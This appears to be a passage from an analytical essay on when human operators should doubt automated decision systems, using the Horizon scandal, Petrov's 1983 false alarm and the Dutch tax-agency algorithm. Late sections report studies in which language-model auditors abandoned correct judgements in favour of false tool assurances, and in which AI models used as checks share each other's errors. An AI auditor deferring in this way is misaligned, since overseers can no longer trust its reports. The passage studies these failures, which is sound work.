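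The Post Office was not much better placed than the sub-postmaster to check the system. The only record of which keys were pressed in a branch was in audit data that the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests. The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to diagnose whether a bug had caused a shortfall, and Fujitsu, as the supplier, had an obvious interest in the answer.

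### The presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters charged with theft or false accounting then faced a legal version of the argument from track record. Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output in court to show that the computer had been working properly. On the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, a presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary replaced this requirement. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, which argues for reform, notes that the change took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. The Post Office had supported the change in the Law Commission's consultation.

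The defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence that Horizon had gone wrong. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the later public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of faults that would not be apparent to a sub-postmaster and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The article also cites Paul Marshall, who traces the presumption to the mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what she typed. Horizon is a counterexample to the first belief, since Fraser found that it did not alert sub-postmasters to the bugs at issue, some of which went undiscovered for years.

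The presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that computers are infallible. A rule like this works badly when it puts that burden on the person who can't get the evidence.

### How the errors came to light

555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and Fraser tried the questions about the software in 2019. He found the most illuminating evidence in Fujitsu's internal files, which included incident records and a log of known errors. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee had written that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Some records showed that Fujitsu had blamed user error even after engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had looked at the problem and ruled that out. Fujitsu disclosed a further 5,000 entries from the error log only after the trial had ended, so Fraser did not consider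 them.

The Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts, and Fraser found more. He concluded that the version used until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of its replacement was questionable. For both versions, he found a material risk that the software had caused an unexplained shortfall. He did not decide what caused any particular person's shortfall, which was outside the trial's scope.

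The Post Office argued largely from Horizon's general record. Fraser thought its expert's overview did little more than assert that Horizon had usually worked well. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in the accounts through a bug. Fraser disagreed, citing the enormous number of incident records, but the comparison would have been poor even if the figures had been right.

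Suppose that in one month, out of 10,000 branches, Horizon creates a false shortfall in 4, while theft and untraced human mistakes create real ones in 6. Horizon has then produced no false shortfall in 99.96% of branches, but four of the ten sub-postmasters the Post Office telephones have no money missing. The barrister's comparison concerned branches in general, but the Post Office accused only people whose accounts showed a shortfall, a group that would include everyone for whom Horizon had created a false one. To judge one of them, the Post Office needed to know how common bugs were relative to theft and mistakes, which the 99.96% figure does not show.

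The Post Office and Fujitsu also lacked the records to work it out. Since 2006 the Post Office had issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts each year, but for most of the time Horizon was in use, nobody could say how many dealt with the effects of bugs. Fujitsu kept no central count of bugs that sub-postmasters had reported. It gave each closed incident a code for the cause, but Fraser found these codes so unreliable that he rejected the evidence based on them. When Fujitsu wrongly closed an incident as user error, the record made it look as if Horizon had been right.

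Sub-postmasters' own payments could mislead in the same way. A sub-postmaster who put £100 of her own money into the till made the cash agree with Horizon, and the accounts alone would suggest that she had accepted the figure. Fraser wrote that nobody can be criticised for "accepting" an entry if they have no choice. In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors were still writing that investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct in branches". That consistency is weak evidence when investigators blame the branch by default if they find no other explanation. That same month the chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on one critic's claims, and later that day a senior colleague told staff to stand down.

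One change to the software gave better evidence. Lottery terminals ran on a separate system, and their sales did not pass automatically into Horizon until the Post Office introduced a data feed in 2012. Corrections connected with the lottery fell from about £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million in 2011, and then to below £1 million in 2012. A data feed would not have solved the problem if its main cause had been sub-postmasters' carelessness or dishonesty, and Fraser treated the change as the repair of a deficiency in Horizon. The fall does not show that bugs had caused the earlier discrepancies, however, since an automatic feed also removes typing mistakes.

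By 2019 the experts agreed that the current version was relatively robust. Fraser also refused to infer from this that earlier versions had been reliable, because the system had become robust partly through the Post Office finding bugs in those versions during live use and having them fixed.

Courts began to quash the convictions after the judgment, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion in redress by 30 September 2026. The government has also announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

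### Where reform stands

The presumption appears to remain in force even though the convictions have been overturned. In January 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on it, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the review would consider whether prosecutors should have to prove that software was working before a court accepts its output. The call closed on 15 April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry's page still listed it simply as closed.

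Jo Hamilton, a former sub-postmistress wrongly convicted of false accounting, says in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the burden of proof should be reversed, so that the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working. This seems fair where the prosecution controls the system and the defendant does not. But nearly all evidence now passes through a computer, and having to prove each one reliable could slow down trials. The ministry has therefore suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. Legal Cheek reports that the ministry also cautioned that new rules of evidence would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding what it knew. Under the old section 69, somebody at Fujitsu might well have been willing to testify that Horizon was working properly.

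AI raises a further difficulty because a system can work exactly as designed and still be wrong. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* describes both section 69 and the presumption as outdated for this reason. It cites systems that output probabilities, such as biometric tools for identifying suspects. If a face-matching system is wrong in 3% of cases, proof that it was operating properly on the day doesn't rule out one of those errors. As with the inspector and the refrigerated containers, a court would need to know how often the system is wrong about photographs like the one in evidence.

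### What a good record is still worth

The Horizon case shows the danger of relying too heavily on a track record, but ignoring track records causes errors too. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that users frequently follow algorithms less than they should. Fraser also warned against routinely applying his findings about the older versions of Horizon to the one in use in 2019. An operator who distrusts a repaired system because of its predecessor's faults relies too heavily on a track record, as the Post Office did.

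The port's figures show that an inspector who ignored the software's good record on dry containers would make more errors. The software is right about these containers 99% of the time, and an inspector reading the images herself is right 90% of the time. If both judge only whether a container holds contraband, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 108 of every 1,000 dry containers. The software will be right on 99 of those and the inspector on nine. If she always followed her own reading, she would make 100 errors instead of the ten she would make by following the software. But on 1,000 refrigerated containers, they would disagree on 428, and she would be right on 369 of those.

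## Grounds for doubt that need no second source

The third premise of the argument against doubt is that nothing the operator knows about the case counts against the output. This may be false even for an inspector who has no manifest, weighbridge reading or telephone, because she may still know something about the software, how rare contraband is, or what will happen if the recommendation is wrong. This knowledge is relevant to how far she should believe the software and whether she should act on its recommendation, even though she can't learn from it what is in the container.

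### Undercutting and rebutting

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the reason to believe something. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take a distinction between two kinds of defeater from the philosophers Pollock and Cruz and apply it to decision aids. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the system's output is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the system is unreliable in this case, but it does not show that the output is false.

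In one of their examples, a program labels the animal in a video clip a cat. If a separate system detects barking on the soundtrack, that is a rebutting defeater, because barking suggests the animal is a dog. If an analysis shows that the program relied mostly on the grass in the picture, that is an undercutting defeater, because grass is a poor reason to think the animal is a cat, even though it may well be one.

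They also give formal definitions, which come from Kotzen (2019). Let H be the claim that the output is true, E the fact that the system produced it, and D the possible defeater. D is a rebutting defeater if it makes H less probable both by itself and in combination with E:

p(H | D) < p(H) and p(H | E and D) < p(H | E)

D is an undercutting defeater if it reduces the support that E gives to H. Kotzen prefers to measure this support by the logarithm of a ratio:

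p(E | H) ÷ p(E | not H)

The ratio is the rate at which the system gives this output when the output is true, divided by the rate at which it gives it when the output is false. Suppose the port's software raises an alarm for 99% of containers with contraband and for 1% of clean ones. The ratio is 99, so an alarm is strong evidence of contraband. Then a technician who has not seen the container tells the inspector that a worn part has pushed the false alarm rate up to 20%. The ratio drops to about 5. If the fault made the software raise an alarm for every container, the ratio would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and an alarm would be no evidence of contraband.

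### What an operator can know about a system

To doubt one output more than the rest, the inspector usually needs to know of a weakness in the software and see a sign that it affects this container. Knowing that the software sometimes fails isn't enough, because its 97% accuracy already reflects those failures. With the refrigerated containers discussed earlier, she knew of the weakness and could see the cooling unit, which was a sign that the weakness applied but not evidence about the cargo.

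Refrigerated containers are one example of a case that differs from the system's training data. Such a mismatch can arise because the developers collected an unrepresentative sample or because the world has since changed. Operators may not respond to it sensibly without help. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin which suggests that lay users without instructions rely on algorithms more in these cases than in others.

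An inspector can detect a damaged sensor by comparing several cases. If the morning's images, from forty shippers, all have the same dark stripe down the left side, the fault is almost certainly in the scanner, because that many shippers are unlikely to have packed cargo that produces the same stripe. To notice this, the inspector needs only to remember the earlier images.

Missing inputs are harder to spot. If the software normally uses a container's weight and the weight is blank today, its output rests on less information than its outputs in the trials did. Sometimes the designers left the information out. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe systems in the United States that estimated people's employability from little more than their occupation, education, work history and county. An official who knows that such a system cannot take self-taught skills into account has some reason to distrust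 its low scores. If she learns that the person in front of her has taught himself to program, she also has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that his score is too low.

Inconsistent outputs also give an operator grounds for doubt. Suppose the inspector scans a container twice, and the software recommends opening it the first time and releasing it the second, after the lorry has moved half a metre. At least one recommendation is wrong. If the software is equally accurate on containers with and without contraband, and its errors on the two scans are independent, the results cancel out, and her estimate of the chance of contraband should return to what it was before the first scan. If the two results matched, the second would add less support than an independent check, because software that misreads a stack of tiles once will probably misread it again.

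A few grounds for doubt apply to everything a system produces. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention software that Wu and Zhang developed in 2016 to predict criminality from photographs of faces. There is no scientific evidence that anyone can infer criminality from a face, so users have reason to doubt every prediction the software makes, even without a sign that a particular one is wrong.

The risk is that an operator who wants to overrule a system can nearly always find something unusual about the case. Weggemans describes a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consult a risk assessment tool before deciding whether to hold defendants until trial. If judges had followed the tool, 90% of defendants would have been released without posting money, but fewer than a third were. Judges were also more likely to overrule the tool and impose harsher terms on black defendants than on similar white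 defendants. In a survey about such tools, under 10% of the judges who responded thought the tools predicted crime better than they did. The Kentucky judges may have had good reasons in some cases, but a known weakness in the tool would not explain why they overruled it more often to impose harsher terms on black defendants.

### When most alarms are false

The inspector may have grounds for doubt even if the software is working perfectly. Suppose that one container in 1,000 holds contraband, and that the software is right about 99% of containers with contraband and 99% of clean ones. These are the results to expect from 100,000 containers:

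| | Contraband | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. An inspector who hears that the software is 99% accurate will probably assume, wrongly, that a flagged container almost certainly holds contraband. The software wrongly flags only a small share of clean containers, but there are so many of them that false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

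The operator should doubt the alarm because contraband was very improbable before it sounded. This base rate is not an undercutting defeater in Kotzen's sense, because the likelihood ratio is still 99 and the alarm still raises the probability of contraband from 0.1% to 9%. The second premise of the argument against doubt fails here, since a system that is reliable about containers in general can be unreliable about the ones it flags.

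The base rate also limits how much an undercutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. If the inspector learns that the scanner was broken when it cleared a container, she should ignore the result and go back to the base rate. The chance of contraband then rises about a hundredfold, from about 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the container is still very probably clean.

Operators often don't know the base rate. The port can't work it out from the containers its inspectors open, because they mostly open the suspicious ones. It could open a random sample, but even 300 containers without a find would be consistent with a base rate as high as about 1 in 100, at which half of all alarms would be correct. The inspector may do better to count how many flagged containers hold contraband. If she finds it in about one of every eleven she opens, she knows roughly how often an alarm is correct at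 this port, at least until the traffic changes.

She can also make the opposite mistake and apply a base rate the system has already used. Suppose the software displays "9%" next to a flagged container, and 9% of containers with this score hold contraband. That score already reflects how rare contraband is. If she lowers it again because contraband is rare, she will end up at about 1 in 10,000, which is far too low.

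Whether a score reflects the right base rate depends on how the developers built the software. Because real contraband is scarce, they might train it on a collection of images in which half the containers hold contraband. A score of 99% could then be correct for that collection, while only 9% of the containers with that score at the port hold contraband. The inspector can't tell this from her screen. The port can find out by checking how many of the containers that scored 99% in ordinary traffic held contraband.

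### When being probably right is not enough

If a flagged container has a 9% chance of holding contraband, the inspector should believe that it is clean. But if opening it costs €1,000 and missed contraband costs €50,000, as in the earlier example, she should still open it.

The same reasoning can tell an operator not to act on an output that she believes. Suppose software labels some benefit claims as fraudulent, and an official decides whether to stop the payments. Stopping an honest family's benefit does 20 units of harm, while paying a fraudulent claim does one. If the probability of fraud is p, stopping the payment has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p), and continuing it has an expected cost of p. She should stop it only if

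p > 20 × (1 − p), which means p > 20/21, or about 95.2%.

If 95% of the fraud labels are correct, they are not quite reliable enough to justify stopping payment. Stopping 100 labelled claims would wrong five honest families and do 100 units of harm, while paying them would let 95 fraudulent claims through and do 95 units. At 96%, the official should stop the payments. But at 95%, she can accept that a claim is almost certainly fraudulent, have no criticism of the software, and still be right to pay.

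More generally, if a wrong action is k times as bad as a wrong failure to act, acting requires a probability above k ÷ (k + 1). The threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and it falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, when wrongly failing to act is 20 times as bad. The relevant probability is that this particular output is correct, not that the system is right overall.

Philosophers disagree about what a person must know before she acts on a claim. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss a popular rule that she should use a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it is true. Nobody can know something false, so anyone who acts on a wrong output breaks the rule, though perhaps blamelessly, like a man who goes to the fridge for milk without knowing that someone has stolen it. The rule doesn't much help an official who can't tell which outputs are wrong. They also mention Brown's 2008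 proposal that the standard can be lower or higher than knowledge, depending on the context. This fits the calculation better, since the threshold rises with the harm a wrong action would do.

The official might be able to check the claim before deciding whether to stop or pay it. If an output has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost 100 units, following the output carries an expected loss of 5 units. A perfect check that costs 2 units would save an average of 3 units after its cost. At the same price, a check that caught only 40% of errors would break even, because it would prevent an average loss of 2 units.

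A check has value only if it could change what she does. In the benefits example, when 95% of labels are correct, her best policy without a check is to pay, with an average loss of 0.95 units per claim. A perfect check would avoid that loss, so it is worth up to 0.95 units. If 99% of labels were correct, her best policy would be to stop the payments, with an average loss of 0.2 units, and the check would be worth only that much. Checking is worth most when she is close to the threshold between paying and stopping. The next section discusses how good a check must be before its result justifies overruling the system.

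### The night of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is probably the most famous person to have doubted a computer. He did so shortly after midnight, while commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked satellite warnings of an American nuclear attack. The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders more warning. Ground radar gave them at most about 15 minutes, and the satellites might extend this to 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year.

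Stanislav Petrov heard a siren and saw the word "launch" light up on a red screen. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that he only had to pick up the phone to reach the top commanders, but that he couldn't move. The rules required him to base his decision on the computer readouts, but he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. If he was wrong, the first explosions were minutes away. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

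Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, in line with the sun and a missile base in Montana. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like a missile's hot exhaust. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but near the autumn equinox it had the opposite effect. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. According to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, the official inquiry also blamed reflected sunlight.

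Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. The best known is that the system showed only five missiles. He had learned to expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, and he thought nobody would start one with five missiles. He could apply this background knowledge without another sensor because the number of missiles was in the system's output.

Some invented figures show how strong this reason could be. Suppose a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely before he counted the missiles. Suppose one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The count then lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 4%. But an attacker might begin with a small strike against the leadership. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that the Soviet Union had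 backup command posts because it could be vulnerable to such a strike. If one real attack in five would begin with so few missiles, the count lowers the probability only to about 29%.

Another false alarm shows where this reasoning fails. *False alarm, nuclear danger* also recounts that in 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The tape simulated a massive Soviet attack, so counting the missiles would have given an officer no reason for doubt. The Americans discovered the mistake by checking the raw data from their satellites, which showed no launches.

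Petrov also distrusted the system, and he knew it unusually well. Weggemans describes him as deputy head of the department responsible for its algorithms, who usually worked as an analyst and served as commander only twice a month. He knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service with faults it intended to fix later. The system had apparently never displayed a missile launch before, but it had been part of the command system for less than nine months. By the rule of three, even 270 nights without an alarm could not rule out a rate of about one false alarm every 90 nights.

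These were reasons to distrust every alert, but Petrov had another technical reason to doubt this one in particular. A detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that the system could have completed them so quickly. This is an example of an undercutting defeater, since it cast doubt on the alert without being evidence about what the Americans were doing. An officer who knew less about the software might have found the same speed and confidence convincing.

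He did have some access to a second source, however. He told the BBC that a group of satellite radar operators had registered no missiles, although they were only a support service and the rules did not let him rely on them. Podvig writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch before he judged the alarm false. Ground radar had detected nothing either, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that it would not have detected a real attack in the first few minutes. The lack of a radar detection at that stage was therefore no evidence for or against an attack.

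The outcome depended on luck in two ways. First, Petrov happened to be on duty. He said that he was the only officer in the team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders. He believed that anyone else would have raised the alarm. Second, his judgement turned out to be correct. Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. An editorial note in a magazine reprint, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), says he decided in under five minutes, "largely on a guess".

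No missiles arrived, so the alert was false, but that doesn't show that Petrov had good reason to think so. Another officer with the same information might have made the same call during a real five-missile attack, and his reasoning would have been just as good. We have to judge Petrov's doubt by what he knew at the time, and on that basis it seems rational. He had reasons to distrust the system in general, to distrust this alert in particular, and to think a real attack would look different.

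His report is harder to defend. If he really thought the odds were 50-50, then "malfunction" claimed more than he believed, and he could have passed on the alert together with his doubts. Whether he was right to call it a malfunction depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. If confirming the alert would have started a nuclear war, as the usual telling has it, dismissing it would be justified even if an attack was fairly likely. Podvig disputes that telling in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), saying that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that information. The alert went up the chain automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. Soviet leaders could first issue a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and then wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

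If Podvig is right, a mistaken confirmation was less dangerous than most people think. A mistaken dismissal was less dangerous too, because the procedure did not depend on launching before the first missiles landed. The stakes were still enormous, but neither mistake was clearly worse than the other. Podvig still thinks it took courage for Petrov to contradict a system the Soviet military was so proud of. The army later reprimanded him for errors in the logbook.

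### The Dutch tax agency

Petrov knew the warning system well because he had worked on it, but most operators have to rely on what someone chooses to tell them. Managers at the Dutch tax agency deliberately told operators as little as possible about its fraud detection system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use that system to show what information could have helped.

In 2011 the agency decided to introduce a system for checking applications for benefits before it paid them. In 2013 it added an algorithm that gave each application a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An official made the final decision on whether to investigate, but at this stage she saw only whether the system had flagged the application as suspicious, with no explanation and no other source of information.

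The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, and officials often followed it. In June 2019 the agency decided to stop using dual nationality in its database queries. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using dual nationality to select cases had been unlawful and discriminatory, but the agency kept requesting the data even after that. The affair and the agency's unnecessarily harsh treatment of suspected fraud contributed to the resignation of the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

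Once an official had decided to investigate, she could look at all the information herself, but this took a long time, and the label had already done some harm. Officials often viewed labelled applicants very critically, and small errors in an application could lead to penalties. A mistake on a form is weak evidence of fraud if honest applicants make it too, but an official who started from the label could easily take it as confirmation.

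Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a method from engineering called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways in which a product could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and decide how to prevent it. For a decision aid, designers can list the ways in which its output could be wrong and ask what information would reveal each kind of error. Applied to the tax agency, this gives results such as the following:

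| Source of error | Information that could reveal it | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | The system is very uncertain, or relied on an irrelevant detail | Undercutting |
| General inaccuracy | The applicant has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years | Rebutting |
| Changed conditions | Fraudsters have changed their methods since the developers trained the system | Undercutting |
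| Missing information | The childcare provider confirms the applicant's account | Rebutting |
| Bias | A different nationality would have changed the label | Rebutting, according to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp |

The tax record is useful because in one known fraud, criminals encouraged Bulgarians to register at false Dutch addresses and apply for benefits. Someone who had paid taxes from the same address for years was probably not part of it. But the official needs to know what information the algorithm used. If it had already taken the tax record into account and still flagged the application, clearing the applicant because of that record would count the same evidence twice.

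The last row seems wrong. If changing only an applicant's nationality would remove the label, the label depends on something that should not count, and the official has a strong reason to ignore it. But this dependence is not evidence that the applicant is honest, since a fraudster with two nationalities could get the same result. By Kotzen's definition, it is an undercutting defeater. The official should therefore treat the applicant like any other. At an agency where most applicants are honest, that means not investigating without some further reason.

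A defeater can exist without reaching the person who needs it. After the fraud came to light, the criminals moved to other regions and changed their methods. Many people who worked with the system knew this, but nobody updated the model. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the system could have told officials when Bulgarian nationality had strongly influenced a label and warned them that the old pattern no longer held. An official who saw only that an application was labelled suspicious could not tell whether nationality had affected the label. Even if she had heard about the new methods, she would not have known which labels to doubt.

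## What makes a second source of information independent

A Dutch tax official who knew that the system's labels were out of date still needed other information to tell whether an applicant was honest. The port inspector is in the same position. She might read the manifest, ask a colleague to look at the image, or run a second program. How much any of these should change her mind depends on its accuracy and on whether it tends to be wrong about the same containers as the software.

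### What independence means

Two sources are independent if, given the truth about the case, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. For a system and a check on it:

p(check wrong | system wrong, truth) = p(check wrong | truth)

The words "given the truth" matter because two good sources usually agree just by being right. If the software flags a container and a sniffer dog reacts to it, their agreement doesn't suggest that one influenced the other. The dog is independent if it makes no more mistakes than usual on the containers that the software gets wrong.

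Sources can fail this test without any contact between them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write and test software, explains why with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software reliability. Let b be the probability that the system makes an error on a particular case, and t the probability that the check misses it. Averaged over all cases, the probability that an error gets past both is

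average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the check.

At the port described earlier, one container in 20 is refrigerated. The software is wrong about 1% of dry containers and 41% of refrigerated ones, which comes to 30 errors in every 1,000 containers. Suppose a colleague reviews every image and misses 5% of the software's errors on dry containers and 50% on refrigerated ones. She will miss about 11 of the 30 errors, because most of them are on refrigerated containers, which she also finds difficult. Her average miss rate across all the traffic is about 7%, which would suggest that she misses only two.

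Her replacement might be a specialist in refrigerated cargo who misses only 2% of errors there but 20% on dry containers. The specialist's average miss rate is about 19%, more than twice hers, yet only about two errors get through. The best person to check a system is someone who is good at what the system does badly, even if she is worse overall.

People who work separately may still make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

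### When the operator and the system disagree

Suppose the software and an inspector each answer yes or no to whether a container holds contraband. Their errors are independent, the two answers are equally common, and the software is right 95% of the time whichever answer is true. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. For an inspector with accuracy h, the probability that it is the software is

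0.95 × (1 − h) ÷ [0.95 × (1 − h) + 0.05 × h]

| Inspector's accuracy | Probability that the software is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 16% |

A random guess is independent of the software but worthless as evidence. To justify believing the opposite of what the system recommends, independent information must be more accurate than the system, at least when the two possible answers are equally common. An inspector who is right 80% of the time is a decent judge, but if the software is right more often, she would be wrong to conclude from her disagreement that it is mistaken.

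Her disagreement still raises the probability that the software is wrong from 5% to about 17%. At 5%, opening a container was worthwhile only if an error would cost more than 20 times as much as the check, but at 17% the error has to cost only about six times as much. So an inspector may be right to open a container even though she should still believe the software is right about it.

Several mediocre sources can also outweigh a good one if they are independent. The software has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and an inspector who is 80% accurate has odds of 4 to 1. If two such inspectors independently disagree with the software, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the software is still slightly more likely to be right. With three, their odds multiply to 64 to 1, and the probability that the software is right falls to 23%. But if the second and third inspectors only repeated what the first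 told them, they add no evidence, and the combined odds for the three are still 4 to 1.

### When the check shares the system's errors

Organisations often add a second check to every output and multiply the error rates. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 90% of errors, only 0.5% of outputs should be wrong without anyone noticing.

Suppose, however, that the check shares half of the system's errors and so never catches them. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The check misses all 25 shared errors and 10% of the other 25, which leaves 27.5 errors, or 2.75% of outputs. That is five and a half times the 0.5% found by multiplying. Improving the check to catch every unshared error would only lower the rate to 2.5%.

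Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the system and the check fail independently, and a higher ratio means they fail together more often than independence would predict. The ratio also equals the check's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere, here 55% divided by 10%, or 5.5.

A port could therefore overestimate how well its check works. If managers tested the check by planting contraband of their own choosing, they might well find that it caught 90%, but on the containers that the software gets wrong, it catches 45%. To learn this, they would have to find some of the software's mistakes and test the check on those.

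### What an operator might use as a check

The most obvious check is for the inspector to look at the same X-ray herself. Because she interprets the image separately, she may notice that the software has mistaken a shadow for a pallet, but if the scanner is faulty, both are relying on a bad image. A different kind of sensor provides a better check. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Thales, the manufacturer of the Crotale air defence system, as saying that radar shows that something is flying, while the system's infrared camera lets the operator see whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

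It also matters when the inspector looks. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. Suppose an inspector who is 80% accurate alone adopts the software's answer half the time and otherwise sticks to her own reading. She now catches 40% of its errors instead of 80%. Her agreement would once have raised the probability that the software is right from 95% to 98.7%, but now raises it only to 96.6%. Her disagreement is worth as much as before, though, because she disagrees only when she has used her own judgement. A supervisor should therefore make little of it when inspectors agree with the screen and take it seriously when they object. (Asking people to decide before they see the output is one possible remedy, which a later section examines.)

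Language models also seem to lose their independence when they see a tool's output first. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked eleven model configurations from four vendors to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false, and reported either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

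False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. An assurance gave it no reason to search. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which is within the margin of error.

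The models did not depend on the analyser, since they could read the code themselves. In a preliminary test, one model made 337 claims about the structure of short programs, all correct. But when it audited code for flaws, it several times dropped its own correct judgement in favour of a note. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably reduce this deference. Liu and Gao had more success when they made the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showed it the notes it had refuted. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The study covers only isolated functions in two programming languages, so it provides weak evidence about AI auditors in general and no evidence about port inspectors. Still, if people behave similarly, "release" is the output that most needs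 a second look.

A confidence score comes from the same program and the same image as the recommendation, so it is not a second source. An inspector who treats "97% confident" as support for "release" is counting the software's assessment twice. A low score can be useful because it may identify containers on which the software does badly, but a high score is less reassuring, since whatever makes the software mistake cigarettes for tiles may also make it confident that they are tiles. The Soviet warning system, for example, gave its highest reliability rating to Petrov's false alert.

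Whether explanations are independent is more disputed. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count them as independent verification because the method that produces them is not part of the original algorithm. But that method works from the same algorithm and image, so the explanations are not independent under the definition used here. An explanation may give the inspector an undercutting defeater, but if it highlights a stack of rectangular objects, she learns only that the software took them for tiles, which she already knew. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that explanations will probably miss some kinds of error. They mention outlier detection, which can warn that a case is unlike the training data without explaining the output.

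A second AI model may be less independent than it looks, because it may have learned from much the same data as the first. Ghanem lists other things that two models can share, including a base model, a training procedure, and the tools and prompts around them. Buying the second model from another vendor removes only some of this overlap. In one analysis that Ghanem cites, of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

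Recent studies offer more direct evidence on correlated errors. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents often failed together. Better models can still leave fewer unnoticed errors overall. If a new system is wrong only 2% of the time but shares 80% of its errors with the model that checks it, about 1.6% of outputs are wrong and unnoticed, compared with 2.75% before. But the checking model now removes only about a fifth of the errors, so an organisation that pays for it gets little for its money. Ghanem adds that nobody has yet directly measured how often models fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software.

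A simpler instrument, such as a weighbridge, may help more. Floor tiles weigh far more than cigarettes, and whatever misleads the software about an X-ray image has no effect on a weighbridge. Ghanem makes a similar point about checking code, saying that conventional analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. As with the Dutch applicant's tax record, the weight helps only if the X-ray software hasn't already used it.

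The manifest is a separate record that is useful when it contradicts the software but is much weaker as confirmation. A smuggler who packs cigarettes behind a layer of tiles will also write "tiles" on the manifest, so the software and the manifest will be wrong for the same reason. A record from a different office can still share the system's errors, because one dishonest person can cause the errors in both.

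### Information that exists but is out of reach

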